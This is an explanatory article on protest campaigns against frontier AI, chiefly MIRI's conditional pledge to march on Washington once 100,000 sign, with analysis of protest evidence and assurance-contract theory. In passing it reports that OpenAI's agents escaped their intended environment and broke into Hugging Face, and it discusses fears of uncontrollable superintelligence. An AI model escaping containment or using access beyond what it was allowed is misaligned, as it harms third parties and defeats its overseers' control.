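# Protest campaigns against AI development: pledge marches, street protest and the evidence on their effects

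## What the campaigns want and how a protest could work

Protest campaigns against AI development try to stop or slow it through marches, rallies, walkouts, fasts and blockades. They usually target frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop. The campaigns began in 2023, and most have been small.

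### The worry

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Nobody has built it, and the campaigners want to stop anyone from doing so. Their main fear is that people could not control it. Engineers train a modern AI model on data instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, and they cannot yet make sure that it pursues the goals they intend, a problem researchers call alignment. If a superintelligent system pursued other goals, people might be unable to correct it or switch it off. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that has studied advanced AI for over two decades, holds the starkest view. Its appeal *March to Stop Superintelligence*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone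 on Earth.

Some people inside the companies share a weaker form of the worry. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Earlier that summer, OpenAI's own agents had escaped their intended environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a press release by the protest group PauseAI (2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell says most experts put the chance of human extinction at 10 to 50 percent if companies succeed in building superintelligence, though the release cites no survey for that range.

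### Three demands

MIRI wants an international treaty that bans the development of superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted one for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI's campaigners argue that a ban in one country would achieve little, because developers elsewhere would carry on until one of them succeeded. As precedents, they cite governments' decisions not to pursue the largest nuclear warheads and the most dangerous bioweapons. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a speaker presenting the treaty proposal argued for stopping now because nobody knows how far development can go before it becomes dangerous.

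Campaigners who want a ban disagree about whether it should be permanent. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence that governments would lift only once there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Its signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Stop AI, a group that practises non-violent civil disobedience, wants a permanent ban that also covers less capable systems, starting at artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as any AI smarter than humans. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. PauseAI says they did so because its leaders would not let them take illegal action, according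 to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*.

The second demand is a pause, a temporary halt to building more capable frontier AI; campaigners also say moratorium or freeze. PauseAI, a network of local groups that the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started in 2023, has the most detailed version. In its proposal of October 2024, PauseAI (2024) would forbid the training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, unless their developers could guarantee safety. A model would fall under the rule if it met any one of these tests:

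- it has more than 10^12 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model;
- its training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic;
- its developers expect it to be more capable than GPT-4.

An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, would approve large training runs and look for hidden ones by tracking chips, inspecting data centres and rewarding whistleblowers. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical images, would stay legal. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so the 2024 wording would now cover products already on sale. PauseAI also concedes that alignment may prove unsolvable, in which case it would never allow the training to resume.

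Stop the AI Race, a campaign that marches between company offices in San Francisco, asks for something smaller. It wants the head of every major AI company to commit publicly to a conditional pause, in which the company would stop developing new frontier models if every other major developer credibly did the same. The writer Robin Sloan joined its march in July 2026 because of that wording. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) admired the precision of the demand and said he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general. A chief executive who agrees gives up nothing until the rivals agree too. The difficulty is making the pause credible, since somebody would have to check that the others had really stopped.

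Other campaigners care most about who makes decisions about AI. Pull the Plug, a British group that opposes the harms of AI products already in use, wants the public to have democratic control over the technology. The coalition in which it marched with PauseAI asked the British government to set up binding citizens' assemblies on AI, according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026). In a citizens' assembly, a small number of members of the public hear experts at length and then make recommendations. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* casts doubt on whether assemblies would have much influence in countries that lack even basic AI regulation. Public control would also not necessarily lead to a pause, because an assembly that listened to all the evidence might vote to go faster.

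Irreplaceable, an American campaign that veterans of climate groups launched in August 2026, joins the two. Its slogan is "a say, a stake, a slowdown", and its first large action is a national walkout on 20 October 2026. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*, a hostile account, notes that the group names no donors and shares a strategist with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk. Irreplaceable's banners call for a freeze now, but its *Our Plan* sets a goal of binding federal rules by January 2030. The walkout's Boston organisers want a national freeze, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026). By MIRI's reasoning, a national freeze would only move the work to other countries. PauseAI takes a position in between. It wants individual countries to act at once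 but does not expect any of them to hold out alone for long.

### The first protests

The idea of a pause reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, but the companies did not stop. PauseAI took its central demand from the letter. Its supporters held an international day of protest on 21 October 2023 and called another demonstration for 1 November at Bletchley Park, where the British government was hosting a summit on AI safety (Campaign for AI Safety, 2023).

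The next round came on 13 May 2024, a week before the second summit, in Seoul. Gordon (2024), in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, counted protests in thirteen countries, including Brazil, Germany, Australia and Norway; PauseAI counted fourteen cities in twelve countries. The crowds were small. About 20 people stood outside the British technology ministry in London, according to ReadWrite (2024). At the New York protest, outside Microsoft, the journalist Garrison Lovely saw most passers-by walk on. Those who stopped were supportive, and the most common objection he heard was that disaster was inevitable. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has said turnout is low because people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting".

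### Five routes to an effect

For years, people worried about advanced AI worked almost entirely from the inside, as researchers at the companies or advisers to governments. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits them with gains that include President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later rescinded. Protesters believe that outside pressure would make such gains larger and harder to undo. It could do so in several ways, each of which would leave different evidence.

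One way a protest could work is by showing elected officials how many voters care about an issue, which they otherwise have to guess. Marching takes a day while answering a poll takes little effort, so officials can learn more from a large crowd about how strongly people feel. In an appeal to funders, PauseAI argued that good policy proposals already exist but politicians have no incentive to adopt them. If marches supplied that incentive, officials would raise their estimates of public concern, and legislators with many constituents at the marches would back AI bills more often than colleagues from similar districts with fewer marchers. A small crowd could have the opposite effect. MIRI's campaigners warn that small marches can send the wrong message, so they ask people to march on Washington only if 100,000 sign up. PauseAI US has tried to make up for small numbers with personal contact.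 Its rally at the Capitol, which felixdesimone describes in *A future worth fighting for*, drew close to 100 people, and dozens of supporters from 18 states met their representatives. If one of those representatives later backed a treaty, it would be hard to tell whether the rally or the meeting was responsible.

Marches might also change opinions. If they do, support for a pause would rise among people who saw or read about a march and stay flat among similar people who did not. But there may be little support left to gain. PauseAI cites polls in which 64 to 69 percent of Americans favour a pause. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence* reports that the Future of Life Institute's polling found 64 percent in favour of its proposed prohibition and 5 percent for the status quo. Campaigners chose these polls, and answers to questions about an unfamiliar technology depend heavily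 on the wording. Even so, Felix de Simone, the organising director of PauseAI US, described the task as turning existing support into action.

Protests could raise the salience of AI, which is how important people think it is compared with other issues, whichever side they take. A voter can favour a pause and still choose a candidate because of a tax plan. If salience rose, more people would name AI when pollsters asked about the country's most important problems, newspapers would cover it more, and candidates would face questions about it, even if support for a pause stayed the same. Irreplaceable is counting on this for 2028, when it hopes to press every American political candidate to endorse its programme.

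A march can help a campaign even if nobody outside notices, because people who attend meet each other, and some come back to make phone calls, give money or organise the next event. According to an automatically generated summary of *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a participant's account of a PauseAI conference, the protest held there built solidarity but drew little outside attention. Organisers could use membership lists to count how many first-time marchers were still active six months later, which would show whether recruitment works. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said in February 2026 that each of its protests had been bigger than the last, but this is weaker evidence, because alarming news about AI could have drawn the extra people.

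Finally, protesters can target the companies directly. Stop the AI Race marches past their offices, and it invited employees to join its march of 17 September 2026, as its organiser Trazzi wrote beforehand in *Michael Trazzi's Quick takes*. Signs of success would be a chief executive making the requested commitment, or employees refusing work or resigning and naming the protest as a reason. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that he would support a pause in principle, but he said it before the London march of February 2026, so his statement cannot count as a result of that march. Protesters there cited his words to press other chief executives.

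Protest can also do harm by the same routes. De Simone fears that AI will become a partisan issue in the United States, as climate change did. The policy writer Anton Leicht expects a mass movement to fill the debate with unworkable proposals and to burden serious organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters". He thinks more public attention to AI would therefore be harmful, because politicians would pay more attention to worse ideas.

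### Telling an effect from a coincidence

Campaigners often credit a protest with a change because the change came after it. The organisers of Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* write that a million people filled Central Park in June 1982 to demand a nuclear freeze, and that "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". Even if both statements are true, the march may not have caused the change. Fear of war could have led both the crowd to march and the governments to step back.

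The San Francisco march of 17 September 2026 shows how this happens. In the days before it, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI had spoken in favour of slowing down, and Trazzi gave their statements as a reason to march. An organiser interviewed for KTVU's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026) said that politicians and the companies' own chiefs were already pushing to rein in the technology. If Congress had passed a law the following week, the same hacking incidents and executives' warnings could have explained both the march and the law. Timing can also mislead when campaigners pick a date just before a decision. PauseAI protested a week before the Seoul summit, so anything governments agreed there would have followed a protest, whether or not the protest had any effect.

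Researchers get further when an accident decides how large a protest will be. A study that uses such an accident is a natural experiment. Suppose that campaigners plan marches in 100 similar towns on one day, and that it rains in half of them. In the dry towns 500 people march on average, in the wet towns 100. A year later support for a pause has risen by 3 points in the dry towns and by 2 points in the wet ones. The 2 points that the wet towns gained may owe nothing to marching. The extra point in the dry towns goes with 400 extra marchers, which gives an estimated effect of

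(3 − 2) points ÷ (500 − 100) marchers = 0.25 points per 100 marchers.

These numbers are invented, but such studies use the same reasoning. It holds only if rain that day affected people's opinions solely through the protest, and if the wet towns did not already differ from the dry ones, for instance because they lie in a rainy region with its own politics. The method also requires many towns. A single march in London or San Francisco gives a researcher nothing to compare it with, but a walkout at many sites could in principle provide enough cases.

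In a survey experiment, the researcher relies on a random draw, rather than the weather, to vary people's exposure to protest. She might take 2,000 people, show half of them a news report about a march for a pause and the other half a report about something unrelated, then ask everyone the same questions. If 64 percent of the first group and 58 percent of the second favour a pause, the report probably caused the 6-point gap, since chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about 4 points in groups that size. She can also vary the report, describing a crowd of 20 to some readers and 100,000 to others, or comparing a peaceful march with a blockade. However, she measures the response of people she has asked to read about a protest, whereas people can ignore a real one, as most of the New Yorkers who passed the 2024 protest outside Microsoft did.

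Neither method is much use for studying how protests affect the companies, because there are only a handful of them and researchers can't randomly assign which ones face protests. The evidence has to come from what executives and employees said and did, when they did it, and what reasons they gave at the time.

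## The pledge to march on Washington if 100,000 people sign

MIRI wants to hold a march in Washington under the slogan "Don't Build It", but only if 100,000 people promise in advance to come. Each promise is a conditional pledge, which takes effect only if the count reaches that pledge threshold. MIRI will not set a date until then.

### How the pledge works

People sign by leaving an email address on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The march would have one demand, that leaders declare support for an international treaty banning superintelligence and begin drafting it now. After the 100,000th pledge, MIRI would choose a day and aim to give at least a month's notice, or less if an emergency had pushed the count past 100,000. If too few people sign, MIRI says it will put its efforts into other strategies. It gives no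 date for doing so and warns that getting enough pledges could take months or years.

The page's designer calls the scheme a kickstarter, after the crowdfunding website that takes backers' money only if a project reaches its goal by a fixed date, but MIRI's pledge has no deadline. Someone who signed in early 2026 could be called to march years later, when they might have a different job or live in a different country. *Kickstarter for Coordinated Action*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many people worried about advanced AI write, quotes a passage on the same idea from an earlier book, *Inadequate Equilibria*. In the passage, a fictional visitor describes commitments that are timed as well as conditional on a threshold, and adds that people must trust the institution calling for action and know that others trust it too.

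Visitors who do not want to pledge can join a separate list for news. In February 2026 MIRI offered to tell them when the main march reached 100,000 pledges. By the end of May it also offered news of other marches in their area. MIRI says it might host smaller marches in other cities around the world if the Washington march goes ahead.

The designer wanted a page that anyone persuaded by the book would readily say yes to. People also reach it through LessWrong and MIRI's main website. In August 2026 MIRI listed the pledge second among the things supporters could do, after contacting their representatives, and assured them that with 100,000 others "you can be sure your presence will count". The demands differ slightly, since supporters are asked to press their representatives for an international pause on frontier AI, while the marchers would demand a ban on superintelligence.

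It is hard to say how much the march matters to MIRI. One LessWrong commenter suspected that the page mainly gives MIRI an answer for people who ask why, if it expects everyone to die, it isn't organising a march. The commenter recalled that MIRI had dismissed mass campaigning for many years, and that its December 2025 hiring notice for communications staff focused more on persuasion than on organising protests. The pledge is second on a short list of things to do, which suggests a little more commitment than the commenter saw, though listing it there requires nothing of MIRI.

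### The count so far

The first dated count is from 2 February 2026, when the counter stood at 711 pledges. It appears in *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March* (Raemon 2026), an appeal for more signatures by the page's designer, who writes on LessWrong as Raemon and has no other part in MIRI's decisions about the march. He wanted the count above 1,000, which he thought was the lowest number at which visitors would start to believe that the march might happen, and so be readier to sign. On 31 May the counter showed 1,056 pledges, with 1,896 names on the news list.

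That is about 1 percent of the threshold. Even if nobody is on both lists, together they hold fewer than 3,000 people. The pace between the two dates was

(1,056 − 711) pledges ÷ 118 days = 2.9 pledges per day.

MIRI still needed 98,944 pledges on 31 May. At 2.9 a day they would take about 93 years to arrive.

That is not a reliable forecast. Campaigns that spread by word of mouth tend to grow by a percentage, since each new signer can bring in others. The count rose by almost half in those 118 days. If it kept growing by that percentage, it would double roughly every seven months and pass 100,000 early in 2030, almost ninety years sooner than if it grew by the same number of signers each day. Two counts are too few to tell which kind of growth the pledge is following.

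The period was also unusual because it began with Raemon's appeal. Many of the 345 new signers may have come in the first few days, in which case the ordinary pace is slower than 2.9 a day. But MIRI had hardly tried to gather pledges. Raemon described the page as resting on the principle that "conditional kickstarters are cheap", and said MIRI might later decide to push hard. A campaign with advertising and famous supporters could gather pledges much faster.

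On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within days his post had more than 150 million views, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026). One pledge for every 1,500 of those views would have been enough to trigger the march. The pollster David Shor found that the salience of AI among American voters rose as much in one week as in the whole previous year, according to figures quoted in Zvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. The May count of pledges predates both the post and this rise in salience.

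There are reasons to doubt that anything like that happened. Views include repeat views, and many viewers live far from Washington. Even after the jump, Shor ranked AI 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters, about level with crime. People who worry about AI may also be unwilling to give up a weekend and pay for a flight to march.

### The argument over the design

Commenters on *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March* objected to nearly every feature of the pledge. Raemon replied to many of them, speaking for himself and not for MIRI.

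One commenter proposed a threshold of 10,000. Raemon answered that marches of that size do approximately nothing. The commenter disagreed, arguing that a march of 10,000 would get into the news and show people that it was fine to come, so the next might draw 15,000 and the one after that 20,000. The commenter recalled that in Moscow in 2011, the first big rally against election fraud drew 50,000 to 100,000 people and the second about twice as many. Raemon then took back his flat claim and argued instead about the effort involved. He thought the people who already worry about AI safety might all turn out once, but to get even 10,000 the organisers would have to recruit strangers from scratch. They would also have to ask favours of famous people, and he did not want to have to ask twice. He expected 100,000 to take a similar amount of work. He added that the Moscow protests had started with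 a much larger crowd.

Much depends on whether the two sizes cost about the same. Raemon gave no evidence that they do, and it seems doubtful, because ten times the crowd needs more transport and stewarding even if the famous friends cost the same. But the commenter's plan is also far from its goal. Transformer reported that marches in London grew from a few dozen people to about 300 in eight months, and Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* put a later one, in November 2026, at "hundreds".

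Lowering the threshold to 10,000 now would not produce a march soon either. At the pace of February to May, the count would pass 10,000 in about eight years, or in spring 2028 if it kept growing by the same percentage. Those who have signed so far have also only promised to join a march of 100,000. Another commenter was ready to drop everything and fly to Washington for a crowd that size but did not expect to do so for 10,000. The commenter admitted that the number on the page might have influenced that feeling. If many signers feel the same way, MIRI would have to ask them all again.

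Raemon had further reasons for preferring one large march to a series. He would happily go to one protest, but the thought of several exhausted him, and he expected others to find a single request easier to accept. Americans already have plenty to be outraged about, so a campaign might stand out by promising not to keep demanding their attention. A long-running protest against AI would probably also drift into general hostility to technology, which politicians would rightly discount. Finally, the pledge lets organisers see whether a march is likely to work before they commit much to it, which isn't possible with a movement that builds up over years.

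The last of these is the strongest argument for the conditional design. If the pledge fails, MIRI loses only a web page and some of its supporters' patience. But the same design means that people who pledge just give MIRI an email address and wait, so they gain none of the contacts or practice that marchers do. A commenter who saw merit on both sides suggested keeping the large pledge for Washington and adding smaller local ones. The news list, which offers marches nearby, is a small step in that direction.

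People also disagreed about where to march. Several pointed out that those who care most about AI safety live around San Francisco and London, and that a march there would collect its first few thousand pledges much faster. Raemon replied that no city has more than a few thousand people likely to come, so nearly all of a crowd of 100,000 would have to travel or be new to the cause. He thought it would be odd to ask 90,000 people to go to San Francisco to demand an international treaty. San Francisco would suit a protest asking the companies to stop on their own, which he did not think made much sense. One of his critics changed sides after this exchange. Another still held that people are far more likely to join a weekend march in their own city than to cross the country for one, and thought that 100,000 people would make the news wherever they marched.

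Another proposal would set one threshold for each city and a second for the number of cities. Most people would then not have to travel to Washington, but the pledge would be more complicated, since "40 cities of 2,500" is harder to picture than one full National Mall.

The pledge's wording bothered some people who wanted to sign. Many sentences in MIRI's text begin "We believe", including its prediction of human extinction. One reader, who was inclined to put the chance of extinction below 50 percent, saw a decent chance of joining the march anyway but objected that these sentences seemed to speak for everyone who came. The reader also disputed MIRI's claim that a ban in one country is of no use, arguing that an American slowdown of a few months at the right moment might help a great deal. Raemon agreed that the text should present MIRI's beliefs as MIRI's and say that there are many other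 reasons to come. He said the line about single countries mainly showed that MIRI was not naive. He granted that an American ban would be of some use but expected it to be harder to win support for than a worldwide one, since most people would see it as giving up the country's lead for nothing.

He also expected MIRI to replace the slogan and design if the march ever became a priority, and guessed that a protest this large would need to attract people with a wider range of views. He had already suggested an alternative to the slogan, "Build an Off Switch", under which governments would prepare so that they could stop AI development later, without committing to stop now. At the end of May the "We believe" sentences were still on the page.

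An appeal can be broader and still make a specific demand. The conditional pause that drew Sloan to the San Francisco march of July 2026 is an exact demand, but people could support it without believing that superintelligence would kill everyone, perhaps because they worry mostly about jobs or hacking. MIRI's treaty is almost as specific, and MIRI could keep demanding it without the beliefs it presents alongside it. One commenter had signed the pledge without agreeing with the book and thought others would too if the page invited everyone who opposes building superintelligence.

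The prediction in the book's title may also do harm outside the march. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* raises the possibility that a radicalised young man who believes the prediction could come to see arson against a company and its chief executive as the lesser evil. That worry applies with or without a march, and a march would at least give such a person a lawful way to act.

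Finally, nobody knows the date of the march. A commenter calculated that even with 30 days' notice, fewer than half of all possible days would work. Raemon said that he would give the march priority over other plans. He had considered adding a button for people who were 80 percent likely to attend but thought it would complicate the page, so he directed doubters to the news list instead. He also expected most people outside his unusually literal-minded circle to take a pledge to mean only that they would make an honest effort to come. If so, the show-up rate, meaning the share of pledgers who take part, will be well below 100 percent. At a rate of one half, MIRI would need 200,000 pledges to bring the 100,000 people it has in mind to the Mall.

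### Whether a small march does harm

MIRI's reason for the threshold is that small marches "can send the wrong message". This combines two claims, that politicians respond more to a large march than to a small one and that a small march is worse than none. MIRI needs the second claim to justify holding no march if fewer than 100,000 people sign.

Experimental evidence supports the first. In *Demonstrating Power* (2017), Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave showed Belgian national and regional politicians one of several versions of a television news item they had produced about a demonstration. The versions varied four things that the sociologist Charles Tilly believed give a protest its force: how respectable, united and committed the demonstrators seem, and how many of them come. The politicians then answered questions about how important the issue was, where they stood on it and what they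 intended to do. The version they saw affected all three answers, and size and unity had the most influence. The politicians' existing views also strongly affected their answers, but Wouters and Walgrave found no evidence that those views changed how strongly a politician responded to the protest.

The finding about size favours MIRI's high threshold, but the finding about unity complicates Raemon's idea of a broader coalition, since a march open to everyone with a complaint about AI may draw more people who agree on less. This is another reason to keep one clear demand that people can support for different reasons.

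The experiment is a limited guide to how legislators in Washington would respond to a march. It measured what politicians said they intended to do after watching a news item, and stating an intention is easier than casting a vote. It also showed the protest to every participant, whereas a very small march seldom reaches the television news. A march's size therefore affects both whether legislators hear of it and what they think of it.

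None of this shows that a small march does harm. A politician might respond more to 50,000 people than to 500 and still respond more to 500 than to nobody. On LessWrong, one sceptic cited Greta Thunberg, whose school strike for the climate began with a single 15-year-old, but conceded that the example is biased because no one remembers the lone protesters who failed. The sceptic argued more convincingly that if tiny marches damaged a cause, its opponents would stage them on purpose, which they don't seem to do. A tiny march more likely sends no message to the public. MIRI's design does not fully avoid the problem, because anyone who opened the page in May could see that 99 percent of the pledges were missing.

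PauseAI has already marched in Washington for a treaty, without waiting for a set number of people to sign up. According to PauseAI DC's event page, *DC March for an AI Treaty*, marchers planned to gather near the Capitol at noon, walk along the National Mall to the State Department and finish with half an hour of speeches. They demanded that the department begin negotiating a treaty to ban superhuman AI until developers can build it safely and responsibly. They had a permit and promised not to block traffic. The page records that seven people "went". The page is undated, but the march was over by 21 January 2026, and the organisers' offer of sunscreen suggests it took place in a warmer month.

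Seven people registered for the treaty march, but the crowd could have been smaller or larger. At PauseAI's rally at the Capitol on 13 April 2026, attendance exceeded the earlier sign-ups. PauseAI DC's *PauseAI Capitol Day of Action* listed 53 people as going nineteen days before the rally, and the group's listing on Meetup, another events site, had two attendees two weeks before. Felix de Simone, who spoke at the rally, put the crowd at close to 100. Many of them were probably already in town for PauseAI's conference, an advantage the treaty march does not seem to have had. Even if three times as many people came to the treaty march as registered, the crowd was only about 20.

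A march of seven seems to have done MIRI's cause neither good nor harm. A somewhat larger protest shows the trade-off better. On 14 November 2026, days before Donald Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping at a summit in Shenzhen, about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to demand a US-China treaty banning superintelligence. They had set no threshold, and some carried placards with the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The crowd was small even though it met two months after Coxon's post, in the city that several of Raemon's critics had recommended. AFP still sent a reporter, and in Greece, Enikos' *Stop The AI Race* described the protesters' demand in detail but also reported that the movement had so far made little impression. Katia Bravo, a student at the protest, accepted that people might hear it as a whisper, but said there would be silence if the protesters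 stopped.

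## How conditional pledges work and how often people keep them

MIRI wrote its pledge for people who would join a large march but not a small one. The sociologist Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, described such people by their threshold, the number of others who must act before they will. Someone with a threshold of 0 acts even if nobody else does, and someone with a threshold of 50 waits for 50 others. These thresholds differ from person to person, whereas an organiser sets a single pledge threshold for everyone.

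### How a crowd forms without a pledge

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person will join once a certain number of others have, and these thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person at 0 breaks a window, the person at 1 joins, then the person at 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. Granovetter then raised one person's threshold from 1 to 2. The person at 0 still breaks the window, but nobody joins, because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to act first.

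Newspapers would describe these as two very different crowds, though 99 of the 100 people are the same. A small turnout is therefore poor evidence of how many people were nearly ready to come. Low attendance at most AI protests could mean that few people care, or that many are waiting for a bigger crowd.

The reasoning works for any mix of thresholds. Let F(x) be the share of people whose personal threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share who have joined after t steps. At the next step the share is

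r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the crowd stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this to 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. If the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 12, the equation gives a crowd of about 4. If it is 13, nearly everyone joins. The average person is equally willing in both cases, but the wider curve has a few more people at the low end, and they keep the chain from breaking.

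### What the pledge changes

If a conditional pledge has a threshold of 50, anyone who would join a crowd of 50 can sign at once, however few have signed already. In the bell-curve crowd that stopped at 4 people, about 98 of the 100 would join a crowd of 50. All of them could sign, and the pledge would easily reach its threshold.

People who sign a conditional pledge early don't have to act if too few others join them. Everyone can also see how many people have signed, whereas people going to an ordinary march have to set off before they can see how many others have come.

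A conditional pledge can reach its threshold only if at least that many people would join a march of that size. MIRI's pledge, for example, needs 100,000 people who would go to Washington for a march that large. A higher threshold brings in supporters who are too cautious to join a smaller march, but it also requires more signatures.

A low public count can also work against the organiser, because signing takes a little effort and people may not bother if the pledge looks hopeless. Each person then waits for others to sign, and Granovetter's chain recurs at the signing stage. Raemon's wish to get MIRI's count above 1,000 therefore makes sense.

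### The free-rider problem

Economists call this arrangement an assurance contract. Let c be what one person gives up to attend a march, K the threshold, and b(n) the value to that person of a march of n people. For simplicity, b(n) is zero when n is less than K. Without a pledge, someone who travels to a march that turns out smaller than K loses c. A pledge prevents this loss because the organiser never calls that march.

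That solves the coordination problem, in which people who would all like to act together hold back for fear of acting alone. It leaves the free-rider problem, in which people enjoy the result while others do the work. If a march led to a treaty, the treaty would protect people who had stayed at home too. Once n people including our supporter are due to march, attending is worth b(n) − c to her and staying at home is worth b(n − 1). Attending pays only if

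b(n) − b(n − 1) > c.

Suppose a successful march is worth $1,000 to one of 100,000 pledgers, and the trip costs her $300. If she goes, she gains $700. If she stays home, the other 99,999 still march and she gets nearly the full $1,000.

In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, the economist Tabarrok (1998) separates the risk of wasted effort from the temptation to let others do the work, using the example of a town that must build a dike before the river floods. Someone who works on the dike while the others stay at home wastes effort worth 100. The mayor can remove that risk by announcing that work will start only if enough people gather at the town hall. But if the others build the dike, a person who helps ends up with 900 and a person who doesn't ends up with 950, so a selfish person still stays at home.

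Tabarrok also considers townspeople who would never knowingly leave the work to others but don't know that their neighbours feel the same way. Before the mayor's announcement, even they would hold back, since nobody wants to waste a day on a dike that will fail. A pledge to march helps people like these most. The LessWrong commenter who would drop everything for a crowd of 100,000, but not for 10,000, seems to be one of them. Other people enjoy marching or want to tell their children that they were there. If the day itself is worth more to them than c, they will come whether or not they affect the outcome.

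The mayor could go further and build the dike only if everyone in town agrees to help. Then nobody can free-ride, because if one person refuses, the dike isn't built and the town floods. Everyone agreeing is now an equilibrium, meaning that no one could do better by changing only their own choice. But nobody agreeing is also an equilibrium. If walking to the town hall takes even a little effort and everyone expects the others to stay away, they will all stay away. The plan also fails if even one person refuses carelessly.

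Marchers ask each AI company to pause on the condition that all the others do too, and there are so few companies that each refusal matters. A campaign that invites a whole country to march cannot require everyone to join, so almost every signer can assume that the march will go ahead without them.

### Why money is easier to pledge

Assurance contracts work better in theory when people pledge money. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, analysed neighbours who want to buy a streetlight. Each gives as much as they like, and a collector buys the light if the gifts cover the cost and returns them if not. If the light costs $800 and the neighbours have given exactly $800, anyone who takes back a dollar loses the light, so nobody who values it at more than their own gift would do so. Bagnoli and Lipman proved that in every equilibrium the neighbours buy the light if it is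 worth more to them together than it costs.

Their definition of an equilibrium is stricter than the usual one. It excludes choices that another choice would always match or beat, and the result must survive small mistakes by the other players. This rules out the outcome in which nobody gives, which Tabarrok's looser definition allows. They also assume that everyone knows what the light is worth to everyone else, which they admit is a lot to assume. People who are unsure of this may give too little and hope that others make up the difference.

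The theory also fits marches badly because it assumes something that either exists or doesn't, like a streetlight, while a march of 120,000 probably achieves somewhat more than one of 100,000. When Bagnoli and Lipman let the neighbours choose how many lights to buy, one round of gifts no longer guaranteed a good result, and the neighbours needed several rounds.

Tabarrok's solution is the dominant assurance contract, in which an entrepreneur pays people who accept if too few others do. Kling, in *High Fixed Costs and Public Goods*, quotes an example with ten people, each of whom would gain $100 from a project that costs $800. The entrepreneur asks each person for $80 and needs all ten to agree. If anyone refuses, those who accepted are promised a refund plus a bonus. If the other nine accept, the tenth person can pay $80 for something worth $100 or refuse and get nothing. As Cato Unbound's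 *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) explains, each person therefore does better by accepting, whatever the others do.

If the contract needs fewer people than the entrepreneur asks, some can still free-ride. Uncertainty about how much others value the project also weakens the contract. In one version of Tabarrok's model, each person knows only their own valuation, valuations are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, and the entrepreneur sets the terms to maximize profit. In a large group, the project then goes ahead only half the time, even though Tabarrok assumed it cost nothing to produce.

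Refund bonuses worked in laboratory experiments that Tabarrok ran with Tim Cason and Robertas Zubrickas, according to his *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (Marginal Revolution, 2026). The best scheme paid bonuses only to early contributors, according to Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*. In theory, entrepreneurs should never have to pay the bonus, but the Foresight text reports that they do in about 33 percent of cases.

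None of this transfers easily to a march, because the organiser can't enforce the pledges. A crowdfunding site can charge people's cards once a project reaches its goal, but MIRI has only email addresses, so someone who signs and then stays at home faces no penalty. A refund bonus would make matters worse, since people with no intention of marching could sign in the hope of a payout. Tabarrok's mayor can also count people who have already come to the town hall with their tools, whereas MIRI's pledges may be years old when the march takes place. A deposit that signers got back on arrival would help, but it would also put many of them off.

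### Reaching a threshold and keeping a promise

Crowdfunding provides the largest record of how often conditional pledges reach their goals. About four in ten Kickstarter projects do, according to the company's statistics. An abstract in *Alex Tabarrok's Forthcoming or Published Papers* attributes crowdfunding's high failure rate to the standard assurance contract, under which people fail to coordinate because they give only if they expect others to. But these figures don't show how many people would keep a promise to march, because backers whose project succeeds have little chance to break theirs.

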